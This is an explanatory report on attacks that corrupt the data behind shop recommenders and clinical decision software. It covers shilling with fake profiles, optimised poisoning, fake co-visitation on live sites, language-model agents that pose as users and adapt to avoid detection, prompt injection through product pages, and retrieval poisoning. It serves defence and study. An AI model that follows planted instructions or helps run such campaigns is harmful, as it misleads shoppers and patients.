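# Adversarial attacks on recommender systems and e-health systems, and the harm done by corrupted data

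## How recommender and clinical decision systems use data, and where an attacker can change it

A recommender system is software that uses data on users and items to rank items (products, songs, videos, drugs) for a particular user. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients alerts, risk scores, diagnoses or treatment advice. Both turn data from many parties into advice that people act on. These parties include shoppers, sellers, nurses, laboratories, scanner operators and software companies, and few of them can check what the others contribute. Anyone who alters the data can therefore alter the advice, often without changing the software.

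Attacks threaten data integrity, which means that the data are accurate and nobody has altered or fabricated them without authority. Errors also arise without malice. In *Robust Recommender System*, a survey of defences, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) distinguish attacks from "natural noise", such as an accidental click or a present bought to suit someone else's taste. Attacks are hard to find partly because a fraudulent purchase and a mistaken one can look identical in the database.

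### From click to ranking

An online shop records who clicked, bought or rated what, and stores the text and pictures that describe each item. Many recommenders use these records for collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past tend to agree again. A common form of the technique gives every user and item a short list of numbers and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. When a user's numbers and an item's numbers match well, the system predicts high interest, even if the user has never come across the item.

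Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, set this out as an optimisation problem. In simplified notation:

θ̂ = arg min L(θ; D)

Here D is the stored data, θ is all the adjustable numbers, and L measures the prediction error. Training finds the θ with the smallest error on D, and the formula does not account for whether D is true.

A shop has no time to examine its whole catalogue closely when a customer arrives, so it chooses recommendations in stages. Google's teaching page *Recommendation systems overview* describes a common arrangement with three stages. First, candidate generation cuts the catalogue to a shortlist (on YouTube, from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands). A more precise model then scores the shortlist and picks roughly ten items to display. Finally, re-ranking applies further rules, such as removing items the user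 has disliked or lifting newer ones. When the customer clicks on an item, the shop adds the click to the table for the next round of training.

### From scan or record to alert

A hospital's data on a patient include blood tests, scans, lists of medicines and nurses' notes. Staff and machines enter them in the electronic health record or the image archive, and decision software uses them to give advice at the point of care. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the usual forms of this software, which suggest default doses, warn of allergies and drug interactions, help doctors choose tests, and flag inpatients whose vital signs point to deterioration. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records with some decision support.

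Many of these systems follow rules that people wrote. If the chart lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders amoxicillin, a warning appears. An attacker who wants to suppress that warning has to change either the rule or the chart. Machine-learning systems learn from past examples, such as thousands of scans labelled with diagnoses, so an attacker can also target those examples.

The clinician sees the advice, follows or dismisses it, and records what was done. This provides a human check, but an uneven one. AHRQ notes that excessive warnings cause alert fatigue, which makes alerts less effective. It also reports that decision support built into electronic ordering reliably prevents prescribing errors, which implies that doctors act on its advice, and they would trust corrupted advice in the same way.

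### Who can change what

| Who | In a shop's recommender | In a hospital's decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Opens accounts and invents ratings or clicks; posts text that the software reads | Breaks into an image archive or device connection; publishes false medical text; poses as a patient |
| Paying customer | As a seller, rewrites product titles, pictures and descriptions | As a drug or device company, pays the software's vendor to add or shape an alert |
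| Insider | Edits stored ratings, item labels or ranking rules | Enters or edits scans, notes and diagnoses in the course of ordinary work |
| Vendor | Decides what the ranking rewards | Writes the rules or supplies the trained model to many hospitals |

According to Zhang and colleagues, attackers on a recommender mostly either alter the information attached to an item or add fake profiles, which are accounts with invented ratings or clicks. Adding fake profiles is called a shilling attack. Attackers can rarely rewrite a real customer's history.

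Hospitals give more people legitimate access to their data. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider routine insider access the most feasible route for an attack. The insiders they list include radiology technicians, pathology staff, records personnel, data analysts and research coordinators, none of whom would need access to the model's code. Federated learning adds a route through partner hospitals. Each site trains on its own patients' data and sends only model updates to a central server, so the other sites cannot inspect the data behind those updates. A vendor has the widest reach, as Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a corrupted commercial model could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once.

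### Integrity attacks and how they work

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal. Privacy attacks extract information, such as whether a patient's record was in a model's training data. Availability attacks prevent others from using the system promptly and reliably. Integrity attacks leave the system running but make it produce the output the attacker wants. Ward staff are less likely to notice an integrity attack than an outage, because a risk score that is too low looks like any other score.

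An attacker can corrupt the output by corrupting what the system learns from. Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that later outputs change. A seller might open a hundred accounts that give top ratings to several bestsellers and to the seller's own blender; after the next training run, the shop recommends the blender to people who like the bestsellers. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimisation wrapped around another:

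choose M to maximise A(θ̂), where θ̂ = arg min L(θ; D + M)

M is the malicious data and A measures how well the attack meets its goal. The inner part is the shop's ordinary training, run on the real and false data together. The attacker tries a batch of false data, retrains, checks how far the target has moved, and adjusts the batch. An attacker without access to the shop's model can do this on a substitute model. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan.

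An evasion attack alters a single input so that an already trained system makes an error. An input changed slightly, by calculation, to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. For instance, an attacker could change the pixels of a chest X-ray by amounts too small for a radiologist to see, so that the model reports healthy lungs where there is pneumonia. Evasion is the main subject of much of the work on medical images, but it is less prominent in research on recommenders. Zhang and colleagues explain that some recommender methods, such as collaborative filtering, cannot handle a new user or item until the next update, so most of the research concerns attacks on training.

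Language models gave attackers two further routes. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the material a model processes so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. This is possible because the model receives its operator's instructions and that material as one stream of text. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in a product page for any shopping assistant to list that product first.

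Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model searches a collection of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. Retrieval poisoning plants documents in that collection. If a fabricated article on a drug's safe dose ranks high in the search, the model may repeat the false dose, even though nobody has changed the model or instructed it to do so. A single poisoned document can serve several different attacker goals, as in Phantom, a method cited by Vassilev and colleagues.

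### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

A white-box attack assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system's training data, design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none of this knowledge and can only use the system as any customer would. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but defenders test against white-box attacks because they are the worst case.

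How realistic an attack is depends on what the study assumes the attacker can see and change. *Spattack* (2025), a study of attacks on federated recommenders, objects that several earlier methods needed all or much of the shop's interaction history, which an outsider would seldom have. *AlignPoison* (2026) assumes an attacker with less access, much closer to a dishonest seller. This attacker can add a limited fraction of invented histories to the training data, view the catalogue, and send made-up histories to the live system to see what it recommends, but cannot see the model's parameters, the overall popularity figures or real users' histories.

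Most such sellers want promotion, which pushes a chosen item up in the recommendations, or demotion, which pushes a rival's item down. Wang and colleagues contrast these targeted attacks with ones that degrade all recommendations, which they associate with the platform's competitors. Attackers of every kind are limited by the cost of fake accounts and the risk that a clumsy batch will be detected. *Spattack* judges targeted attacks more harmful in practice because they may bias what people see without being noticed.

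Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. If 100 altered scans produce 60 false all-clears, the rate is 60%. The rate means little without knowing how much data the attacker controlled, what the attacker knew, and whether any defence was running. Abtahi and colleagues, drawing on 41 security studies, report that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care models, typically with success rates of 60% or more. They add that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. If so, 250 poisoned images could be enough in a set of a million (0.025%), and collecting more data would not protect the model.

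Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to detect this kind of tampering. A recommender poisoned to promote one blender can remain just as accurate on every other product. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) argues that a clinical model can likewise do well on held-out patient data and still fail when the data is deliberately changed in small ways, and that hospitals deploy such models without formal adversarial testing. Cost is becoming less of a reason to skip that testing. In Eniolade's experiment, two AI agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, each completed all 18 runs of a four-part security audit, for $12 and $8 in fees respectively.

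### The feedback loop

A recommender influences what people see and therefore what they click, and it is then trained on those clicks. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how errors from data collection or model design accumulate over these rounds, as popular items become more popular and obscure ones stay obscure. One cause is that only recommended items receive feedback (*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, 2025), so an item that the system wrongly ranks low gets few of the clicks that would correct the mistake.

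An attacker may therefore need fake accounts only at the start. Suppose fifty fake profiles lift a mediocre kettle into a shop's top ten recommendations. Some real customers see it and buy it, and their purchases enter the next training run. If the shop later deletes the fifty profiles, the real purchases remain in the training data.

How large the effect grows is less certain. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled an online shop that periodically retrained its recommender on new purchases. Sales became concentrated on fewer items with most algorithms, but whether customers also became more alike depended on the algorithm. The simulation did not include attacks. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cautions that such results depend on assumptions about how simulated customers choose, while studies on live platforms are short and subject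 to the platforms' own policies.

In hospitals, good advice can damage the data too. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. When an alert prompts treatment and the patient recovers, the record shows alarming signs followed by a good outcome. A model retrained on such records learns to underestimate the danger of those signs. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to model the effects of retraining. Each round changed the model's AUC, a measure of how well it separates patients who will deteriorate from those who will not, by less than 2%, but the changes added up. Leaving patients who had an alert and no bad outcome out of the retraining data may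 reduce the problem.

An earlier simulation by Vaid and colleagues, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions, found more damage. Their mortality model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged) after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). The two results do not contradict each other, because they use different measures and settings. The CHARTwatch figures are probably the better guide to a single well-run ward, because they are tied to one hospital's actual alerts.

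Text written by AI can re-enter the record in the same way. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in clinical workflows, according to He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a language model on real clinical documents, had it write new ones, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those alone, and repeated the cycle. In one run, on 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200 by the fourth synthetic generation, and the sampled output no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. False reassurance, meaning reports that sounded normal despite dangerous disease, tripled to 40%.

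This test was harsh because the later generations were trained on no human-written records, and the radiology result came from GPT-2, a small, old model. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety, but generating more synthetic text did not. The test involved no attacker, but a false finding that someone planted in a record would reach later training sets by the same route.

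### Incidents and experiments

The nine groups of cases below were chosen because each makes it possible to identify where on these two paths the data changed, or could change, and what advice changed as a result. Some are incidents, in which people manipulated working systems and real users or patients were exposed to the outcome. Others are experiments, in which researchers attacked a system under controlled conditions. An experiment shows that an attack can work on a given system, but not whether anyone has tried it outside the laboratory or whether a doctor would have caught the error.

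Documented poisoning of live systems is fairly rare because the attacker needs some control over training. Vassilev and colleagues list three examples from outside shopping and medicine. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to the malware-checking service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that ransomware. All three systems kept training on whatever the public sent in, as many recommenders do.

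There is less published evidence for hospital models. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight attack scenarios as threat projections, not documented incidents, and the detection delays they give, commonly 6 to 12 months, are their own estimates.

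## Fake user profiles in rating-based recommenders

Research on fake profiles dates from the early 2000s, when many recommenders used star ratings and predicted a person's opinion of an item from the ratings of people with similar taste. Each step is simple arithmetic, so it is easy to see how a fake profile changes a real person's recommendations. Newer systems still use this method. *The Like Trap* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in recommendation systems, describes similarity scoring based on users' likes as a well-documented part of real platforms, and cites engineering accounts from Pinterest and Twitter.

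### How neighbours' ratings become a prediction

Suppose Ana has not seen a certain film. The recommender compares her past ratings with those of every other user and gives each pair a similarity, usually the correlation between their ratings. It then takes the most similar users who have rated the film, called her neighbours, and computes:

p(u,i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u,v) × [r(v,i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |w(u,v)|

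Here p(u,i) is the predicted rating of item i by user u (Ana), r̄(u) is her average rating, and both sums run over the neighbours v. The weight w(u,v) is the similarity between Ana and a neighbour, r(v,i) is the neighbour's rating of the film, and r̄(v) is the neighbour's average rating. Subtracting r̄(v) corrects for generous and harsh raters, so a 4 counts as much stronger praise from a neighbour who averages 2 than from one who gives everything a 4.

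Ana's average is 3. One real neighbour has similarity 0.8 and rated the film 1 point below that neighbour's own average. Another has similarity 0.6 and rated it exactly at average. The prediction is

3 + (0.8 × −1 + 0.6 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 2.43

and Ana is unlikely to see the film recommended. The film's producer now opens three accounts. Each has similarity 0.7 to Ana and rates the film 2 points above the account's own average:

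3 + (0.8 × −1 + 0.6 × 0 + 3 × 0.7 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.7) = 3.97

The difference of 1.54 points is the prediction shift, which is the predicted rating after the attack minus the predicted rating before it. Researchers usually average it over many users and target items. The real neighbours' ratings stayed the same, and none of the fake accounts matched Ana as well as her closest real neighbour did. The fake accounts outweighed the real ones because there were more of them and their ratings were extreme.

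A large shift in the target item's predicted rating does not guarantee that it will be recommended, since its rating may have started too low or other items' ratings may have risen too. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues therefore also measured the hit ratio, the share of users whose top recommendations include the target, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005).

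The calculation above is user-based. An item-based recommender compares items instead. It treats two films as similar when the same people rate them alike, and predicts Ana's rating of a film from her own ratings of similar films. An attacker can change which films the system treats as similar to the target, but not Ana's ratings of them.

### The classic attacks

A fake account that rates only the target item doesn't resemble any real user, so the attacker has to add filler ratings, which determine which users the account is matched with as a neighbour. The four best-known attacks on recommenders differ mainly in how the attacker chooses this filler. In a promotion attack (called "push" in older literature, with "nuke" for demotion), each profile gives the target the highest score and adds other ratings as follows.

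| Attack | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random scores around the average of all ratings on the site | That overall average, which a small sample reveals |
| Average | Scores around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item, which many sites display |
| Bandwagon | Top scores for bestsellers, random scores for some other items | Which products are popular |
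| Segment | Top scores for the favourites of one group, lowest scores for other items | A few items that the group likes |

Earlier work by O'Mahony and colleagues used copies of real users' profiles, which few outsiders could obtain. But O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could still succeed with little knowledge of the domain.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, compared the random and average attacks using about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users and tried to promote or demote 22 films. Against the user-based method, 100 fake users raised the predicted ratings of the target films by 0.83 points on a five-point scale in the random attack and 1.30 points in the average attack. Knowing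 each film's average rating thus made the attack more effective, and even 25 fake users shifted predictions by 1.03 points in the average attack.

The effect on users' actual recommendation lists was larger than one would expect from these figures. Half of the recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films, so Lam and Riedl counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40. The mean rose from 0.57 before the attack to roughly 11.5 after an average attack with 100 accounts (about 1.3% of all users).

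The item-based method was much less affected. Its largest shift was 0.47, and the average user still saw less than one target film in the top 40 after the strongest promotion attack. However, a random attack meant to demote the films made them appear far more often, and Lam and Riedl could not fully explain why. They advised operators to prefer item-based recommenders.

Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack to work against item-based recommenders. They used a MovieLens dataset of 943 users and 1,682 films, and chose as their segment people who had given high ratings to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Each fake profile gave the highest rating to horror films like these and to the target, and the lowest rating to its other items. The recommender then treated the target as similar to the horror films and recommended it to people who liked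 them. The average and bandwagon attacks had little effect on this recommender, but the segment attack strongly promoted the target within the chosen group, and still worked well when the group shared only two favourites. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), by the same researchers, concluded that user-based and item-based recommenders were both highly vulnerable to particular attacks, and that hybrids which also use the content of items might resist attacks better.

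Greg Linden, a co-author of Amazon's published account of its recommender, was less worried. In *Attacking recommender systems* (2007), a blog post on that paper, he argued that fake profiles reach only the users in their neighbourhood, whereas spam on a site with one popularity list for everybody reaches everybody, so attackers gain less from fake profiles and have less incentive to create them. This argument is fair for attackers who want mass exposure but weaker for segment attacks, because someone promoting a children's fantasy novel gains little from reaching readers of gardening books.

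New items are the easiest targets. Lam and Riedl found that the fewer ratings a film had, the more an average attack raised its position in user-based recommendations. A seller has the most reason to promote a product in its first weeks, when there are few honest ratings for the fake ones to outweigh.

### Calculating the best fake ratings

The classic attacks follow fixed recipes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, instead calculated which fake ratings would serve the attacker best. Their targets were recommenders that use matrix factorisation, the technique described earlier in which every user and item has a short list of numbers. In the notation introduced earlier, the attacker's two-level problem is:

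M* = arg max A(θ̂(M)), over every batch M the attacker can submit

θ̂(M) = arg min L(θ; D + M)

As before, D is the real data, M the fake batch, θ the model's learned numbers and L the training error. θ̂(M) is therefore the model the shop ends up with. A measures how well that model meets the attacker's goal, for example by the average predicted rating of the target among real users. M* is the batch that gives the highest value of A. Li and colleagues limit the number of fake users, the number of items each may rate, and the range of the ratings.

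For matrix factorisation, the error is

L(θ; D + M) = Σ [r(u,i) − x(u)·y(i)]² + λ [Σ |x(u)|² + Σ |y(i)|²]

where x(u) is the user's list of numbers, y(i) is the item's, and multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives the predicted rating. The first sum covers every rating, real or fake. The term with λ penalises large numbers, which stops the model from fitting chance quirks in the data.

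M is hard to optimise because it affects the attacker's score only through a complete training run. Trying every batch is infeasible, since 100 fake users with 50 ratings each, on a five-point scale, allow 5^5000 combinations even after the attacker has decided which items to rate. Li and colleagues therefore start from random ratings and improve them step by step. At each step they need to know how slightly increasing each fake rating would change the attacker's score. This depends on how the rating changes the trained numbers and how the trained numbers change the score. The second is easy to work out, but the first has no ready formula because the trained numbers are themselves the result of an optimisation.

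Their approximation relies on the fact that training stops at a low point of the error, where small changes to the learned numbers no longer reduce it. If the users' numbers stay fixed, that condition shows how an item's numbers respond when a fake user f raises a rating of item i by one point:

change in y(i) ≈ [λI + Σ x(u)x(u)ᵀ]⁻¹ x(f)

The sum covers everyone who has rated the item, I is the identity matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. In a simple case, every user's list contains only the number 1, and λ is also 1. The change is then 1 divided by (1 + the number of raters). With eight real raters and one fake one, it is 0.1. With 998 real raters and one fake one, it is 0.001. The change is larger for items with few raters, which corresponds to the vulnerability of new items in Lam and Riedl's experiment.

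After each step, the attacker brings any out-of-range ratings back within the allowed scale, retrains the recommender, and repeats until the batch stops improving. To keep the problem manageable, Li and colleagues randomly chose which items each fake user would rate. The procedure may find a good batch but not the best one.

Fake accounts that rate randomly chosen items are also easy to detect, because real people watch popular films far more often than obscure ones. A statistical test comparing the items rated by fake and real users found a significant difference (p < 0.05). Li and colleagues then built a second version of the attack that is more realistic but somewhat less effective. It favours fake ratings close to each item's normal mean and spread, and a single setting controls how much weight the attack's effect gets relative to that resemblance. With the setting they chose, the same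 test found no significant difference (p around 0.7). They could also make the attack penalise changes to other predictions, which they called leaving a "light trace".

On a MovieLens dataset of 20 million ratings by 138,000 users, both versions changed the target's rating more than fake users with purely random ratings did. The attackers in this white-box test knew the recommender's algorithm, settings and data, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary seller could do.

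Later work extended the method to other recommenders. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) attacked factorisation systems that output a ranked list. It used influence functions, which estimate how training records affect a result, to find the users who matter most for a given target. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to neural networks in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. An outsider has to run such calculations on a stand-in model and hope that the fake ratings also work on the real one. Fake data tuned to a single fixed stand-in may work less well on the real model, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tries to improve this transfer.

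### The 2017 attack on live sites

Experiments on live recommenders are much rarer. In 2017 Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, reported attacks on live features of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. The attacks targeted lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed", which are based on visits, so the attacker doesn't need to invent ratings. A script opens two pages one after the other, and the site counts this as a co-visit, which it treats as evidence that the two items are related.

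The similarity between items i and j was, in the form that Google had published for YouTube,

s(i,j) = w(i,j) / [w(i) × w(j)]

where w(i,j) is the number of co-visits and w(i) and w(j) are the items' total visits. Suppose the last video on a popular clip's list has 2,000 views and 40 co-visits with the clip. Its score, leaving out the clip's own views because they affect every candidate equally, is 40/2,000 = 0.02. A target video with 500 views and no co-visits needs m fake ones such that m/(500 + m) exceeds 0.02, and 11 are enough. Dividing by total views prevents famous videos from appearing on every list, but it makes obscure ones cheap to promote. YouTube also required a minimum number of views, which the target had to reach.

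Yang and colleagues used the term "anchors" for the pages whose recommendation lists they wanted the target to appear on. Their program chose the anchors that would bring the target the most viewers for a fixed number of fake co-visits. To demote a target, they promoted the items just below it until it dropped off the list. This took more fake co-visits than promotion because several items had to rise.

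The team used one server and a service costing about $10 a month that routed the server's traffic through more than 100 addresses around the world. They spent about a week estimating facts the sites did not publish, then attacked for three weeks. They picked 40 targets at random on each site, half to promote and half to demote. They injected about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours on YouTube and eBay, and 3,000 on Amazon and Yelp.

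The clearest result was on YouTube, where each promoted video appeared, on average, on the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchor videos. The attack succeeded on more than half of the chosen anchors. Those anchors had over 600,000 past views in total, which indicates potential exposure, but nobody measured how many people saw or clicked the promoted videos. On Yelp, the average promoted business appeared on the lists of more than 20 restaurants, and on LinkedIn, the average target gained about 15 appearances.

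The attack was less efficient on eBay. The site did not show how often people had viewed an item, so the program wasted visits on bad guesses. eBay also seemed to give much more weight to visits from registered users. The researchers had to open ten accounts by hand. Amazon showed the view-based list only for items with few recent purchases and replaced it with a purchase-based list once sales picked up. The team did not attack purchase-based lists because buying the products would have cost too much.

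Real visitors saw some of the altered lists. Yang and colleagues considered this unavoidable, kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies. They also suggested defences, such as showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000, which reduced the attack's reach by about 40% in a simulation. None of the five sites asked suspicious visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs.

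These results describe the sites as they were nearly a decade ago. Google researchers had published a neural recommender for YouTube by then, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it.

### Fake users written by language models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have put more effort into making fake users believable. Many recommenders now use side features, such as user attributes, and a profile without them stands out even if its ratings are plausible. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) extended an existing profile generator to forge these features too. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier attacks achieved strong promotion or realistic behaviour but not both, so that tests with them understate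 the threat. Their generator uses diffusion, a technique also used in image generators, to turn random noise into a profile in small steps while steering it towards the target.

Language models can also control fake accounts and write their reviews. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes Agent4SR, in which each fake account is a language-model agent with an invented personality and a memory. The agent rates or reviews the target item. Over several rounds, it then picks items that fit its personality from those the recommender shows it, and rates and reviews them too, consulting its memory to keep its opinions consistent. This process, which resembles browsing, replaces the formula that classic attacks used to generate filler ratings. The attacker needs little advance knowledge because the recommender supplies the items.

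Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, see a weakness in that design because accounts run by agents working alone from the same instructions may repeat one another's habits. In their system, a coordinator directs the whole group. Some agents make harmless ratings to test whether the shop is accepting them, others build up an ordinary history, a few trusted accounts promote the target, and the rest stay idle. The coordinator monitors the recommendations its accounts receive. If the target stops rising or the shop seems to be discarding ratings, it slows the campaign or changes the agents' roles.

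In the published tests, this group of agents promoted targets more strongly than earlier attacks with the same budget, made standard detectors less effective and did less harm to the other recommendations. It also needed no training in advance, whereas some older methods had to train a new generator for every target. It is less clear how much an outsider could achieve, because the published procedure lists the clean table of interactions among its inputs. If the agents themselves use that table, and it isn't only there to simulate the shop, they know more than a seller would.

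Nguyen and colleagues also point out that websites increasingly let AI agents rate, review and buy on a user's behalf. A shop that allows this can no longer treat automated behaviour as proof of fraud.

Recommenders built on language models also learn from click histories, so fake histories can poison them. In *AlignPoison*, the attacker promotes an item to people whose history contains a chosen trigger, by default a popular product. Many real users have popular products in their histories, which the bandwagon attack also exploited two decades earlier.

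### Catching fake profiles

Accuracy tests would have done little to reveal the attacks in Lam and Riedl's experiment. No attack raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale, even when the target films appeared very often in the recommendations. But each fake user had rated every film in the catalogue, so counting the ratings per account would have exposed them all.

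Most detectors examine accounts. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* describes a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell real profiles from fake ones, trained on features of known attacks. Williams (2006) likewise used some features specific to particular attack models. Such detectors work best against attacks their designers have already seen.

Even an accurate detector runs into the base rate, the share of accounts that are fake to begin with. Take a shop with 1 million accounts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fake. The detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of the real accounts:

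- It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts.
- It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 real ones.
- Of its 19,400 flags, 9,500 are correct, or about 49%.

If the shop deletes every flagged profile, it removes more real customers than fakes. With 1,000 fakes instead of 10,000, fewer than 9% of the flags would be correct. This is one reason to give suspicious data less weight instead of deleting it, as Yang and colleagues recommend when a detector is imprecise.

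Another remedy is to check only the flagged accounts a second time. *SemanticShield* (2025) narrows the users to a list of suspects and gives each suspect's history to a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, along with background on how genuine users of that site behave. The model scores each history from 1 to 5, and the system treats accounts that score below 3 as fake. Suppose such a check confirmed 90% of the flagged fakes in the example and wrongly confirmed 10% of the flagged real accounts. That would leave 8,550 fakes and 990 real users, so about 90% of the final flags would be correct. However, the total number of undetected fakes would rise from 500 to 1,450.

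That calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Profiles written by a language model make this assumption less reliable, because an account with ordinary ratings and coherent tastes may pass both stages. *TH-GNN* (2026) reports that Agent4SR's profiles systematically evaded detectors that looked for odd ratings or odd language. Detectors that use only the network of users and items miss mismatches between an account's reviews and its ratings. Detectors that use only text don't help where users leave ratings without reviews, and neither kind considers time.

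Timing may be the most useful of the three clues. Forty accounts can each have a believable history and still all rate the same little-known kettle in the same week. *TH-GNN* proposes a detector that adds timing to the network of users and items. An attacker can respond by spreading the ratings over months, and a coordinator that slows down under suspicion already does this in part. But a slow campaign is less useful to someone launching a product.

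### What tests on public datasets leave open

Apart from the 2017 study, the attack results above come from experiments on copies of rating data, which researchers could freely poison before retraining the recommender. Adding a fake account to such a copy costs nothing, but a real shop can limit how fast new accounts rate items, require a phone number, or count only ratings from people who bought the item. If ratings require a purchase, a seller who buys their own product through a fake account gets most of the money back, but loses the money spent on other sellers' products to make the account look normal. Attack papers seldom estimate these costs, so it remains unclear whether a successful attack would also be profitable.

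Attack sizes measured as a percentage of users may not apply to larger systems. An attack of one percent takes about nine fake profiles among Mobasher's 943 users, but a million at a shop with 100 million customers. The comparison is especially unreliable for neighbour-based methods. A fake profile affects a user's recommendations only if it is among that user's closest matches, and in a large population the real matches are probably closer and harder to displace. New products with very few ratings would remain vulnerable at any scale.

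Researchers usually attack one model, but a commercial recommender combines several stages and signals that outsiders cannot see, so these tests can overstate an attack's effect. Yang and colleagues could not move some entries in Yelp's lists, and suspected that paid placement or reviews played a role. Tests can also understate the effect if they end after one round of training, because they miss the real purchases that a successful promotion attracts.

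The effect of these attacks on people is the least studied. Hit ratio measures how often an item appears in recommendation lists, not whether users buy it or regret doing so. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people who saw a manipulated prediction tended to shift their own rating towards it. Real users may therefore reinforce the false ratings, although it is unclear whether the participants changed their opinions or only the ratings they reported.

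Finally, experiments on public data usually treat every original account as honest, though nobody can be sure of that. Lam and Riedl undertook their study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were faking ratings for new films. They searched the site's data for signs of this and found none. That was only modest reassurance, because their own experiments had shown that attacks disturb the usual measures very little. Firmer evidence of manipulation comes from commercial platforms, including music services where bots play the songs.

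## Fake plays, fake reviews and coordinated accounts on live platforms

Between 2017 and 2024 Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected millions of dollars in royalties for songs played by his own software. Few cases of fake activity on live platforms are as well documented, because prosecutors quoted his emails at length in the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Smith later pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. His plea establishes that he took part in the fraud, but many of the details below come from prosecutors and were never tested at trial.

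### How bot listeners earned royalties

Streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music generally do not pay a fixed price per play. They set aside a share of their revenue and divide it in proportion to plays:

payment = R × s / T

Here R is the royalty pool, s is the number of plays of one musician's songs, and T is the number of plays on the whole service. Suppose R is $1 million for one month and T is 200 million, so each play earns half a cent. A musician with 1 million plays receives $5,000. If bots add 2 million plays of someone else's songs, T rises to 202 million. The musician now receives about $4,950, and the owner of the bots about $9,900. The service still pays out $1 million, so the loss falls on the other musicians, each of whom loses too little to notice.

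To produce such plays, Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open accounts under invented names. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts, typically on family plans, which cost less per user. In October 2017 he emailed himself a breakdown of the operation. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts with 20 bots each, or 1,040 bots. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, which leaves a little over two minutes per song and hardly any time for pauses. Together the bots could produce 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent per play, he expected $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

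So many plays of a few songs would attract attention. Smith wrote to an associate in May 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." The plays would average about 6,600 a day per song if spread over 100 songs, which is a lot for an unknown artist, but only about three if spread over 200,000.

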